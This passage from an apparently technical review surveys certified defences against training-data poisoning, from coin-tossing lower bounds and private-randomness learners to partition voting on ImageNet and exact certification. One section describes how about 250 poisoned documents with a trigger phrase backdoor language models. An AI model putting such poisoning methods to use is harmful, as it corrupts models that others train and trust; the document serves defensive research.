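The approach fails for very flexible classes. A large neural network can usually fit the training data perfectly while giving a new input either label, so the learner would have to abstain almost everywhere. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) addresses this by measuring how complex a rule is. For a chosen budget b, its learner reports a label and two levels of complexity. The lower level is the complexity of a rule that gives this label with at most b mistakes, and the upper level is the complexity of the simplest rule that gives a different label with at most b mistakes.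 The prediction is correct if at most b examples are poisoned and the true rule's complexity is below the upper level.

Suppose the bank now allows any pattern of incomes and measures complexity by how often the prediction switches as income rises. If at most one record is false, a rule with one switch can predict that the applicant on 58 will repay, but a rule that predicts default needs at least three. The bank can therefore rely on "repay" if it believes the true pattern switches fewer than three times. For the applicant on 43, one switch is enough for either answer, so the learner abstains.

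Blum and Saless consider attackers who only add examples. The argument also covers replacements when the complexity measure doesn't depend on the data, as here, because it then uses only the number of mistakes the true rule makes on the file.

Computation is another obstacle, because the original method has to retrain the classifier for every test input to find the best rule that gives each label. Blum and Saless avoid this in some special cases, including the count of switches, by reusing work from the training stage. For a neural network, a defender would also need a measure of complexity under which the true rule is simple and no rival rule is.

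## What changes when labels are noisy, and does the learner's randomness help?

If two applicants have the same income and only one of them repays, no rule based on income can be right about both. Learning theorists call a setting agnostic when they don't assume that a perfect rule exists. They then judge a learner by its excess error, its error minus that of the best rule in the class. In this setting, an attacker with a small budget can defeat any learner that doesn't use random numbers.

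### The poisoned coin

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 borrowers with the same income, about half of whom repaid. When another person with that income applies, the bank can only guess whether they will repay, and it will be wrong about half the time even if the records are clean.

Hanneke and colleagues study this situation as a coin-tossing game. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and must predict the next one. The attacker knows how that next toss will land and may replace 200 of the 10,000 before the learner sees them.

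A natural strategy is to predict whichever side came up more often. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it is within 200 of 5,000 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. If the next toss will be heads, the attacker changes up to 200 heads to tails, which nearly always gives tails the majority. Changing at most 2 per cent of the data therefore raises the learner's error from 50 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

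More data makes the attack easier, because the standard deviation grows only as the square root of the number of tosses. With a million tosses it is 500, so replacing 2,000 of them, or 0.2 per cent, has the same effect.

### Every deterministic learner has a bad coin

A learner that requires 5,300 heads before it predicts heads is safer when the coin is fair, but it is vulnerable when the coin lands heads 53 per cent of the time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner, one that always gives the same answer for the same training set, has a weak point of this kind.

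Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing n clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A sensible learner predicts tails if every toss was tails and heads if every toss was heads, so α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Since α is a polynomial in p, it equals ½ for some p between 0 and 1.

For that coin, a random training set is equally likely to lead to "heads" or "tails". Michel Talagrand proved an inequality which implies that most training sets are then close to one that leads to the other answer. For either answer, the probability that the attacker needs more than b replacements to produce it is at most 2e^(−b²/n). With n = 10,000 and b = 200, this is 3.7 per cent, so an attacker who can make 200 replacements can force the wrong answer at least 96.3 per cent of the time.

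If the learner knew the coin's bias, its error would be at most ½. Under attack, its error is close to 1, so the attack at least doubles the best achievable error, apart from a term that vanishes as the data grows. The attacker's share of the data can shrink at a rate of about 1/√n. The result applies to any class with at least two rules, because two rules that disagree on a single input are enough to create the coin problem.

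A partition vote, which keeps the error to order dη when a perfect rule exists, still gives a weaker guarantee here. Hanneke and colleagues use a base learner whose error on n clean examples is at most C(OPT + d/n), where OPT is the error of the best rule and C is a constant. Under attack, the error of the vote is then at most

6C × OPT + 42C × dη

Since C must be at least 1, this bound is uninformative if the best rule is wrong more than one time in six. It is more useful when labels are only slightly noisy. Counting every noisy label as another poisoned example would be cruder, because it would multiply OPT by d as well. The lower bound shows that no deterministic learner can reduce the factor on OPT below 2. Hanneke and colleagues left open what the best factor is and whether randomness would help.

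### Looking at fewer tosses

Randomness helps the learner. Suppose the learner secretly picks a few of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. The table gives the learner's error when the attacker replaces 200 tosses.

| Tosses the learner uses | Error, fair coin | Error, coin with 75% heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% |
| 51 | 61% | 25% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 25% |
| all 10,000 | almost 100% | 25% |
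| Best possible without an attack | 50% | 25% |

A learner that copies one random toss is hard to attack, but it does badly on the lopsided coin because it ignores most of the evidence. A learner that takes the majority of 51 random tosses almost always identifies the lopsided coin's more common side. On average, only one of the 51 tosses has been replaced, and reversing the majority typically takes about three replacements. Even for the worst coin, the excess error is about 12 percentage points.

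Chornomaz and colleagues show that using about 1/η tosses keeps the excess error to order √η for any coin. They explain that the method doesn't extend directly to other classes because, although changing one toss usually doesn't change the majority, changing one example in a small subsample may change a general learner's prediction.

If a single replaced example can ruin a training run, training on a subsample of k examples can add up to kη to the error, beyond the clean excess error, which is of order √(d/k). Choosing k to minimise the total gives a bound of order (dη)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, when dη is 0.001 this bound is 10 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for √(dη).

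### Choosing a rule by its training error

To reach the better rate, Chornomaz and colleagues use all the data but choose the rule at random. For a class of m rules, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to

e^(−t × training error of h), where t = √(log m / η)

The learner is more likely to choose rules that make fewer mistakes, but it is not certain to choose any particular rule. An attacker who replaces a share η of the examples can change each rule's training error by at most η. The probability of choosing any given rule therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2tη).

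A larger t makes the learner more likely to choose the best rules but gives the attacker more influence. On average, the chosen rule's training error exceeds the lowest in the class by at most (log m)/t. With the t above, both this excess error and the attacker's influence are of order √(η log m).

The coin problem has two rules, "always heads" and "always tails", so t is about 5.9 when η is 2 per cent. If the attacker reduces the share of heads from 50 to 48 per cent, the learner's probability of predicting heads falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. The learner's error under attack is 56 per cent for the fair coin and 29 per cent for the coin with 75 per cent heads.

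Many classes contain infinitely many rules, and the learner must first reduce them to a finite list. It draws about √(d/(4η)) examples from half of the training set and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. It then chooses among these rules by their errors on the other half. The first sample is small enough that it includes a replaced example with probability at most √(dη).

The resulting excess error is at most 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)). No learner can guarantee an excess error below √(dη)/36 once the training set is large enough, so the rate is optimal up to the logarithm. The constants are far apart, though, and the upper bound falls below 100 per cent only when dη is less than about four in a million. The rate is also less favourable than the rate dη for perfect rules, since halving the excess error requires cutting the attacker's share to about a quarter.

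### Why the square root is unavoidable

The lower bound starts from F(p), the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin with bias p. The attacker can make these tosses look like they came from a coin with bias p + η or p − η by changing a fraction of about η of them.

With η = 2 per cent again, a good learner should usually predict tails for a coin with 36 per cent heads and heads for one with 64 per cent. Otherwise, its error is well above the best achievable even without an attack. F must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 over these 28 percentage points, or seven steps of four points each. In at least one of those steps, F rises by about a seventh or more.

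The attacker chooses a coin in the middle of that step. If the next toss will be heads, the attacker makes the coin look two points less likely to land heads, and if it will be tails, two points more likely. This raises the error by at least half the change in F, or about seven points. For general η, the range is of order √η wide and each step is of order η wide, so the increase in error is of order √η.

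A class with VC dimension d can label some set of d inputs independently of one another. Suppose the bank has 10,000 records spread evenly over ten income levels, and the attacker can replace 20 records. If all 20 are at the applicant's level, the attacker has replaced 2 per cent of the 1,000 records there, though only 0.2 per cent of the whole file. The attack therefore works as well as 200 replacements did when everyone had the same income.

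Chornomaz and colleagues also draw the coins' biases independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner, so that the learner can't infer one coin's bias from the others. They show that more data doesn't remove the problem, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker causes an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many training-set sizes.

### When the attacker sees the random bits

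The learner that uses 51 random tosses and the earlier defence that trains on one random subsample both depend on keeping their random choices secret from the attacker. In learning theory, this is called private randomness. If the randomness is public, the attacker sees the random bits before choosing the replacements.

Public randomness can help, even though a learner with known random bits is deterministic. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any learner that works with private randomness can be converted into one that does at least as well with public randomness.

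The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1. For each input, it computes the probability P that the original learner predicts 1, and it predicts 1 if r is at most P. Over the draw of r, it predicts 1 with probability P, as the original learner does.

In the coin example, suppose the next toss will be heads and the attacker can reduce P from 0.50 to 0.44. An attacker who can't see r reduces P and succeeds if r turns out to be above 0.44, which has probability 56 per cent. An attacker who can see r succeeds in the same cases. If r is 0.3, no permitted attack brings P below 0.3. The attacker who sees r knows in advance whether the attack will work, but doesn't succeed more often.

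This doesn't contradict the lower bound for deterministic learners. For every r there is a coin that lets the attacker force either answer, but the coin's bias is fixed before the learner draws r, and any given coin is vulnerable only for a narrow range of r. For the fair coin, that range is about 0.44 to 0.56, and the attacker gains nothing when r falls outside it.

The protection therefore holds only on average over r. If the bank published r = 0.9 and kept using it, applicants from a group in which about 69 per cent repay would be easy targets until it drew a new r. The conversion can also make the learner's rule more complicated. Choosing one rule at random gives a rule from the class, but comparing r with P separately for each input may produce one outside it.

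### A vote removes the randomness

Smoothing also uses random numbers, but they don't affect the result of an exact majority vote. Jia and colleagues define bagging's prediction as the label with the largest probability over all possible subsamples. The training set determines those probabilities, so the same training set always gives the same prediction.

The lower bound for deterministic learners therefore applies to bagging and to any other smoothed learner that takes an exact vote. This is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in either paper. The coin attack changes only labels, so it also works against smoothing designed for label flips.

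For example, after the attack on the fair coin, a single run of the learner that uses 51 tosses is wrong with probability 61 per cent. A vote over all possible runs chooses the majority answer, so it is wrong almost every time. A vote over only 1,000 runs makes little difference, because a majority that large will almost certainly show up in the sample.

The certificates remain valid. When the labels for an input are almost evenly split, the vote is close and its certificate is small, so a bank that fears 200 replacements would know not to rely on the prediction. For the coin with 75 per cent heads, the exact vote achieves the lowest possible error despite the attack. The lower bound therefore matters most for tasks with many inputs whose labels are almost evenly split.

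A defender has to choose between voting and randomizing the answer. Voting can guarantee that a prediction won't change, but it fails completely on some close cases. Randomizing makes close cases harder to attack, but it guarantees only that the answer's probabilities won't change much. A bank may also find it hard to justify deciding loans at random, even if random decisions are harder to manipulate.

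### Certificates from differential privacy

The method of choosing rules by their training error comes from differential privacy, where it is called the exponential mechanism. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Changing k examples then changes that probability by a factor of at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. For the coin learner, ε is about 0.0012, so 200 replacements can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.27.

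Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing borrows from this theory. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) had already used it against poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They measure an attack by a score that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the score can't be negative, k changes to the training set can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. With ε = 0.1, halving the expected score takes at least 7 changes, and reducing it to a tenth takes at least 24.

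This guarantee covers changed, added and deleted examples. It applies to a single randomly trained model and requires private randomness, meaning that the attacker may know how the learner generates its noise but not the noise it drew.

Group privacy also gives a certificate for a vote. If the winner has a vote share of p, the other labels together have 1 − p, and k changes can raise that to at most e^(kε)(1 − p). The winner keeps its majority as long as

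k < (1/ε) × log(1 / (2(1 − p)))

With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the certificate covers 16 changes. It describes an exact vote, so the lower bound for deterministic learners applies to it.

Private training of neural networks usually satisfies a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the bound on each probability. Under the original definition, an attacker can never reduce a positive cost to zero. With δ above zero, the lower bound on that cost reaches zero after a finite number of changes, and the definition then guarantees no protection.

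The private networks that Jia and colleagues compared with bagging on handwritten 1s and 7s met this weaker definition, with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.00001. The formulas show why those networks certified nothing at 50 poisoned images. Suppose the networks get 97 per cent of test images right when trained on clean data. The defender can bound either how far their accuracy falls or how far their error rises.

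| Poisoned images | Accuracy guaranteed by bounding accuracy | Accuracy guaranteed by bounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 96% |
| 3 | 39% | 93% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% |

Bounding the error gives a much better guarantee when only a few images are poisoned, but both guarantees fail well before 50. Under group privacy, each additional image multiplies the attacker's possible influence by e^0.3, or about 1.35, whereas with bagging it affects at most about another 0.4 per cent of the subsamples.

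The private networks may have been safer than these figures suggest. Ma and colleagues attacked private linear models and found that changing 10 of 317 training examples had little effect, while changing more had progressively larger effects. On a dataset of wine ratings, changing 100 of 1,598 examples was enough for an effective attack. None of the attacks did as much damage as the theoretical bound allows. The bound may be loose, since it depends only on the learner's privacy, or better attacks may exist.

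Some of the looseness comes from describing a learner by a single pair (ε, δ). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* instead uses the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. Each pair guarantees that the winner's vote share after the attack is at least e^(−ε)(p − δ), and the defender uses the largest of these bounds. The bound at ε = 0 is the total variation bound. The full profile contains the same information as the Neyman–Pearson search, so using it does not weaken the guarantee.

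Profiles are also easier to combine across the thousands of steps in a training run. If γ is again the chance of selecting an example at each step and σ the relative size of the noise, a step with a large σ/γ behaves almost like one with ordinary Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ/γ. For two labels and T steps, this approximation gives a certificate for R additions or removals as long as

R < σ/(γ√T) × Φ⁻¹(p)

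This is the formula for Gaussian noise on a test image, with a number of training examples in place of a distance. For example, with σ = 2.56, γ = 0.00256 and 3,125 steps (eight passes through the data), a vote share of 0.9 certifies 22 additions or removals, or 11 replacements. Training for four times as many steps would halve the bound.

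## How far do the guarantees reach for models trained today?

Most certified accuracies so far come from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and similar collections of small images. Models in wide use today learn from far larger datasets, and many write text instead of choosing a label. A defender who wants a certificate for such a model can train many smaller models and have them vote, or try to certify a single ordinary training run.

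The number of training runs need not be the main obstacle to voting. A thousand models, each trained on 100 MNIST images, together process 100,000 images per pass, only 1.7 times the training set, and a partition vote uses each image once. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images per model, the ratio rises to ten. The more persistent problems are that every prediction requires running all the models and that each model learns so little.

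### A vote on a million photographs

In 2023, Wang and Feizi tested partition voting on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in a thousand classes, a larger dataset than in earlier tests of certified poisoning defences. Narrower networks kept the training time down, but accuracy fell quickly as the data was split into more parts.

| Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Right class among the top 100 guesses | Most replacements it can certify |
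|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 32.9% | 35.9% | 92.7% | 0 |
| 4 | 24.0% | 32.1% | 92.0% | 1 |
| 9 | 15.4% | 23.6% | 86.9% | 2 |
| 16 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 83.2% | 4 |

Splitting the training set into even three parts, too few to certify against a single replacement, reduced accuracy by nearly a third. Voting added only 3 to 8 percentage points here, whereas on MNIST it could turn models that were right half the time into a classifier that was right 93 per cent of the time. Wang and Feizi conclude that in practice the individual models need decent accuracy. They estimate how many parts a defender can use by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs. The defender can find that number with little compute by training a single small model on a fraction of the data.

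Accuracy falls less on coarser tasks. If the right class only has to be among the top hundred guesses, splitting the data into sixteen parts lowers accuracy only from 97 to 83 per cent. Networks that learn from fewer examples would let a defender use more parts at the same accuracy, so the 2023 figures aren't a permanent limit. Still, four replacements are only about 0.0003 per cent of these photographs.

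### 250 poisoned documents

Language models get much of their training text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training text.

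Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

At the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the number of poisoned documents needed for the backdoor hardly changed. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work with 100.

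Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They also saw it in fine-tuning, where raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study is small by current standards, and more complicated behaviours may take more documents to teach. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that developers normally do after pre-training. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

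### Counts and fractions

250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. A developer who considers an attack on 0.001 per cent of the data too small to matter would be roughly right about the smallest model and wrong about the largest. For this attack, the number of documents is a better measure of the danger than their share of the training data.

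A constant count is also easier to defend against by voting. Certifying against 250 documents takes the same number of parts however large the dataset is, so each part grows with the dataset. Gao and colleagues' positive results on learnability require the attacker's budget to grow more slowly than the data, and a constant budget meets that condition.

But an attacker may be able to place many more than the 250 poisoned documents that one attack needed. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger training set also offers more places to insert poison. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common pre-training dataset.

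More training data doesn't help against an attacker who can replace a fixed fraction of it. If that fraction is 0.27 per cent, then even when all the models agree, a subsampling vote can certify nothing unless each model trains on at most 256 documents, which is too little text to train a useful language model from scratch.

The certificates also depend on whether the attacker adds documents or replaces them. Souly and colleagues describe an attacker who can modify training examples arbitrarily, but their experiments insert poisoned documents among clean ones. The attack itself would probably work equally well either way, because losing 250 ordinary documents from a training set of billions of tokens would hardly affect the model.

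The table shows what certifying against 250 documents would require in a training set of 260 billion tokens, the amount used for the largest model. It assumes a vote margin of 0.9, no sampling error, documents of similar length and 20 tokens per parameter. "Planted" means that the poisoned documents are already in the file that the defender holds, so the certificate has to cover their deletion.

| Defence | Attack | Largest share of the data per model | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
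|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition by hash | replaced | 1/1,112 | 0.23 billion | 12 million |
| Partition by hash | planted | 1/556 | 0.47 billion | 23 million |
| Subsampling | replaced | 1/418 | 0.62 billion | 31 million |
| Subsampling | planted | 1/109 | 2.4 billion | 120 million |

With subsampling, a defender who can rule out replacement could therefore use models up to four times as large. Even then, each model would be about a hundredth the size of the model it is supposed to stand in for.

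### From one label to a page of text

The certificates described so far each guarantee one label. A language model could choose each token by vote, and the whole answer would stay the same if every vote had a large enough certificate. This is harder to achieve for long answers. If each token independently had a 99 per cent chance of a sufficient certificate, only 37 per cent of 100-token answers would be fully guaranteed.

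Much of that guarantee would needlessly protect against harmless changes of wording. Certifying only against particular words, as Ghitu and Wicker do, suits a developer who can list the few outputs that would do real damage, but it's hard to make such a list for open-ended conversation.

Developers could also limit voting to fine-tuning, which takes far less data and computation than pre-training. The certificate would then hold only if the pre-trained model is clean, just as the image certificates depended on clean ImageNet features. This is harder to assume for a model trained on web text, because an attack on pre-training succeeded with 250 poisoned documents.

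### Certified and demonstrated robustness

Under a voting certificate, a model counts as lost as soon as its data contains one poisoned example, but real attacks often need many more. Suppose a developer split those 260 billion tokens into sixteen parts of about 16 billion tokens each, which is within the range of dataset sizes that Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker would have to backdoor about eight of the sixteen models to threaten the majority. If each model took between 100 and 250 documents, the attacker would need 800 to 2,000 in total, even if they could choose which part each document went to, while the certificate would cover at most eight.

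This estimate comes from one kind of attack, and a better attack might need fewer documents. Wang and Feizi measured the same gap directly on photographs. They put a black square in the middle of randomly chosen training images and changed their labels to one target class, then measured how often test images with the same square got that label. The table compares a 16-by-16-pixel square with a single black pixel.

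| Images poisoned | Large square, single model | Large square, 16 parts | One pixel, single model | One pixel, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

These attacks replace existing images, and with sixteen parts the vote can certify against at most four replacements. It still worked well against the one-pixel trigger with 3,843 poisoned images, nearly a thousand times as many. Wang and Feizi explain that splitting the data also splits the poison, so each model may get too few poisoned images to learn the trigger. Each of the sixteen models got about 240, and a single model trained on the full dataset hadn't learned the trigger from 384.

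The large square is much easier to learn than the one-pixel trigger. With 128 poisoned images, each model was trained on only about eight of them, and the attack still succeeded 83.5 per cent of the time. A developer who had tested only the one-pixel trigger would have badly overestimated the defence. The certificate covers far fewer poisoned images, but it holds for any trigger, including untested ones.

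Gao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their 2021 experiments on MNIST. For nearest neighbours, they could calculate exactly how many replacements were needed to change a correct prediction, which is half the vote margin, rounded up. With many neighbours voting, accuracy stayed at around 80 per cent against 100 replacements tailored to each test image, below the 91.1 per cent that bagging certifies for the same number of replacements.

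For neural networks, the researchers knew of no efficient attack that was provably the best, so they used a simple one. They added b copies of the test image to the training set, labelled with the class that the model considered second most likely. The resulting accuracies show only that an attacker can do at least this much damage.

### Bounding every model that training could produce

A certificate can be larger if it accounts for how training works. *Abstract Gradient Training* follows a single ordinary training run and computes, for every parameter, a range containing all the values an attack could produce. If the predicted label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted attack can change the prediction. The defender doesn't need to take a vote or change the training algorithm.

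Suppose a training algorithm uses batches of 100 examples and limits each example's gradient for one parameter to between −1 and 1. The gradient determines the direction and size of the change to the parameter. Replacing five examples in a batch can move the average gradient by at most 5 × 2/100 = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, this shifts the parameter by at most 0.01 in that step. Over 100 such steps, the direct effects alone could add up to a shift of 1 in either direction. The true range is wider, because the gradients of the untouched examples also depend on parameters that have already shifted.

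The example shows why the method works best with large batches and short training runs. The method also assumes that every parameter reaches its worst case at once, although the replacements that push one parameter furthest rarely do the same to another. The ranges therefore grow quickly and are especially loose for classification with many labels.

The framework's guarantee covers replacement by arbitrary examples, but it assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the data stay fixed, so each new example takes the position of the one it replaces. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the reordering that Gao and colleagues allow their adversary.

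Training usually takes less than twice as long when the ranges are computed too. For label flips on MNIST, the method took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a partition vote among 3,000 models. The features were 32 numbers computed from each image without using the labels. The partition vote certified more at every attack size, but the faster method sometimes beat Rosenfeld and colleagues' smoothed linear classifier when there were few flips.

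The larger case studies don't involve arbitrary replacement. In one, a small network first learned to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, and then only its final layer was trained on a new type of scan that might be poisoned. About 600 false labels in each batch of 6,000 were enough to lower the guaranteed accuracy to the network's accuracy before the new training. In another, the final layers of a steering network were trained on video from a self-driving car, and an attacker could slightly alter the video's labels. The paper illustrates replacement with logistic regression on 3,000 points in a plane, where the guarantees against replacement were weaker than those against the other three kinds of attack compared.

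### Exact answers for very small models

Writing the training run as an optimization problem can make the ranges much tighter. The attacker's choices and the network's on-off decisions become integer variables, and a solver searches for the worst outcome. *Abstract Gradient Training* tests this on a classifier with ten parameters, trained on 128 points, where the attacker can flip one label. The simple ranges took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 339.7. Solving the whole run as one exact problem took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3.

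*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* also includes the test inputs in the problem, so the answer is the exact damage of the best possible attack. Any solution the solver finds along the way is a working attack, and any bound it proves is a valid certificate. The defender therefore knows the gap between certified and demonstrated robustness even if the solver stops early, and that gap is zero if it finishes.

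This approach currently works only for tiny problems. The experiments used a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training examples. One experiment let the attacker replace the measurements of eight of 80 iris flowers with any values in a fixed range. In another, with 100 points in a plane, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the best attack only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound.

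On these datasets, the exact method did much better than earlier methods that bound the training run, including the ranges above, which guaranteed an accuracy of zero in every setting tested. But the solver's running time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, and we can infer very little about a model with billions of parameters from a certificate for a linear layer trained on 100 points. For now, the exact method is more useful for checking how loose faster certificates are than for certifying large models.

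### An attacker who watches the model learn

All these certificates assume that the attacker prepares the poisoned data before training starts. A company that keeps updating a model from user feedback faces attackers who can see how the model responds and adapt their next contribution. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives certificates against such an attacker.

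In this threat model, training examples arrive one at a time, and each comes from the attacker with a fixed probability ε. This resembles malicious noise, where chance also decides which examples the attacker controls. The attacker knows everything the learner has done so far, but can only use examples from a permitted set, such as inputs up to a certain size.

The certificate limits the model's average loss over a long run. Bose and colleagues assign a number λ(θ) to every possible state θ of the model and look for a constant c such that, whatever the attacker does next,

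loss at θ + expected change in λ ≤ c

When we add this up over many steps, the changes in λ cancel except for the first and last values. If λ is bounded, their share of the average becomes negligible, so the average loss can't exceed c. The defender can try different functions λ to find the smallest c, and can reduce it further by adjusting the learning rate and regularization.

Bose and colleagues could efficiently compute a certified limit on the loss that poisoning can cause when estimating an average or training a linear classifier. They tested it on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, with 1 to 5 per cent of the examples poisoned. Three kinds of attack caused less loss than the certified limit.

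Researchers have also certified a simple reward model, which scores how helpful a language model's answers are. Developers use such scores to train language models, so poisoned feedback on the answers could affect the language model too. The reward model was linear and used features from a pre-trained language model, which must be clean for the certificate to hold. The guarantee covers average loss, so a user couldn't rely on it to determine whether an attacker had changed the score of a particular answer.

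### Noise on the test input doesn't protect the training set

Randomized smoothing is best known as a defence against changes to test images, and the certificates it gives in that setting cover only those changes. They don't guarantee that the model is safe from poisoning. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the certificate still holds, but it applies to the poisoned model.

Poisoning can also make the guarantee much smaller. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that does this by imperceptibly altering training images of one class without changing their labels. The attacker repeatedly simulates the defender's training and adjusts the images to shrink the certified radii.

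For pictures of ships in CIFAR-10, with noise of σ = 0.25, the average certified radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The share of ships that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certificate fell from 86 to 27 per cent. For handwritten 8s, the average radius fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

Training on noisy images stops some poisoning attacks. Mehra and colleagues tested poison designed to lower the accuracy of an ordinary network. It cut that network's accuracy on the targeted CIFAR-10 class from 93 per cent to less than 1 per cent, while a network trained with Gaussian noise stayed at 88 per cent. The protection disappeared when the attacker designed the poison to account for the noise.

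Poisoning did less damage to two more elaborate methods of training for large radii, but their average radii on the ships still fell, from 0.59 to 0.38 for one and from 0.50 to 0.27 for the other. Poison designed against one training method also worked against the others, so an attacker wouldn't need to know which one the defender used.
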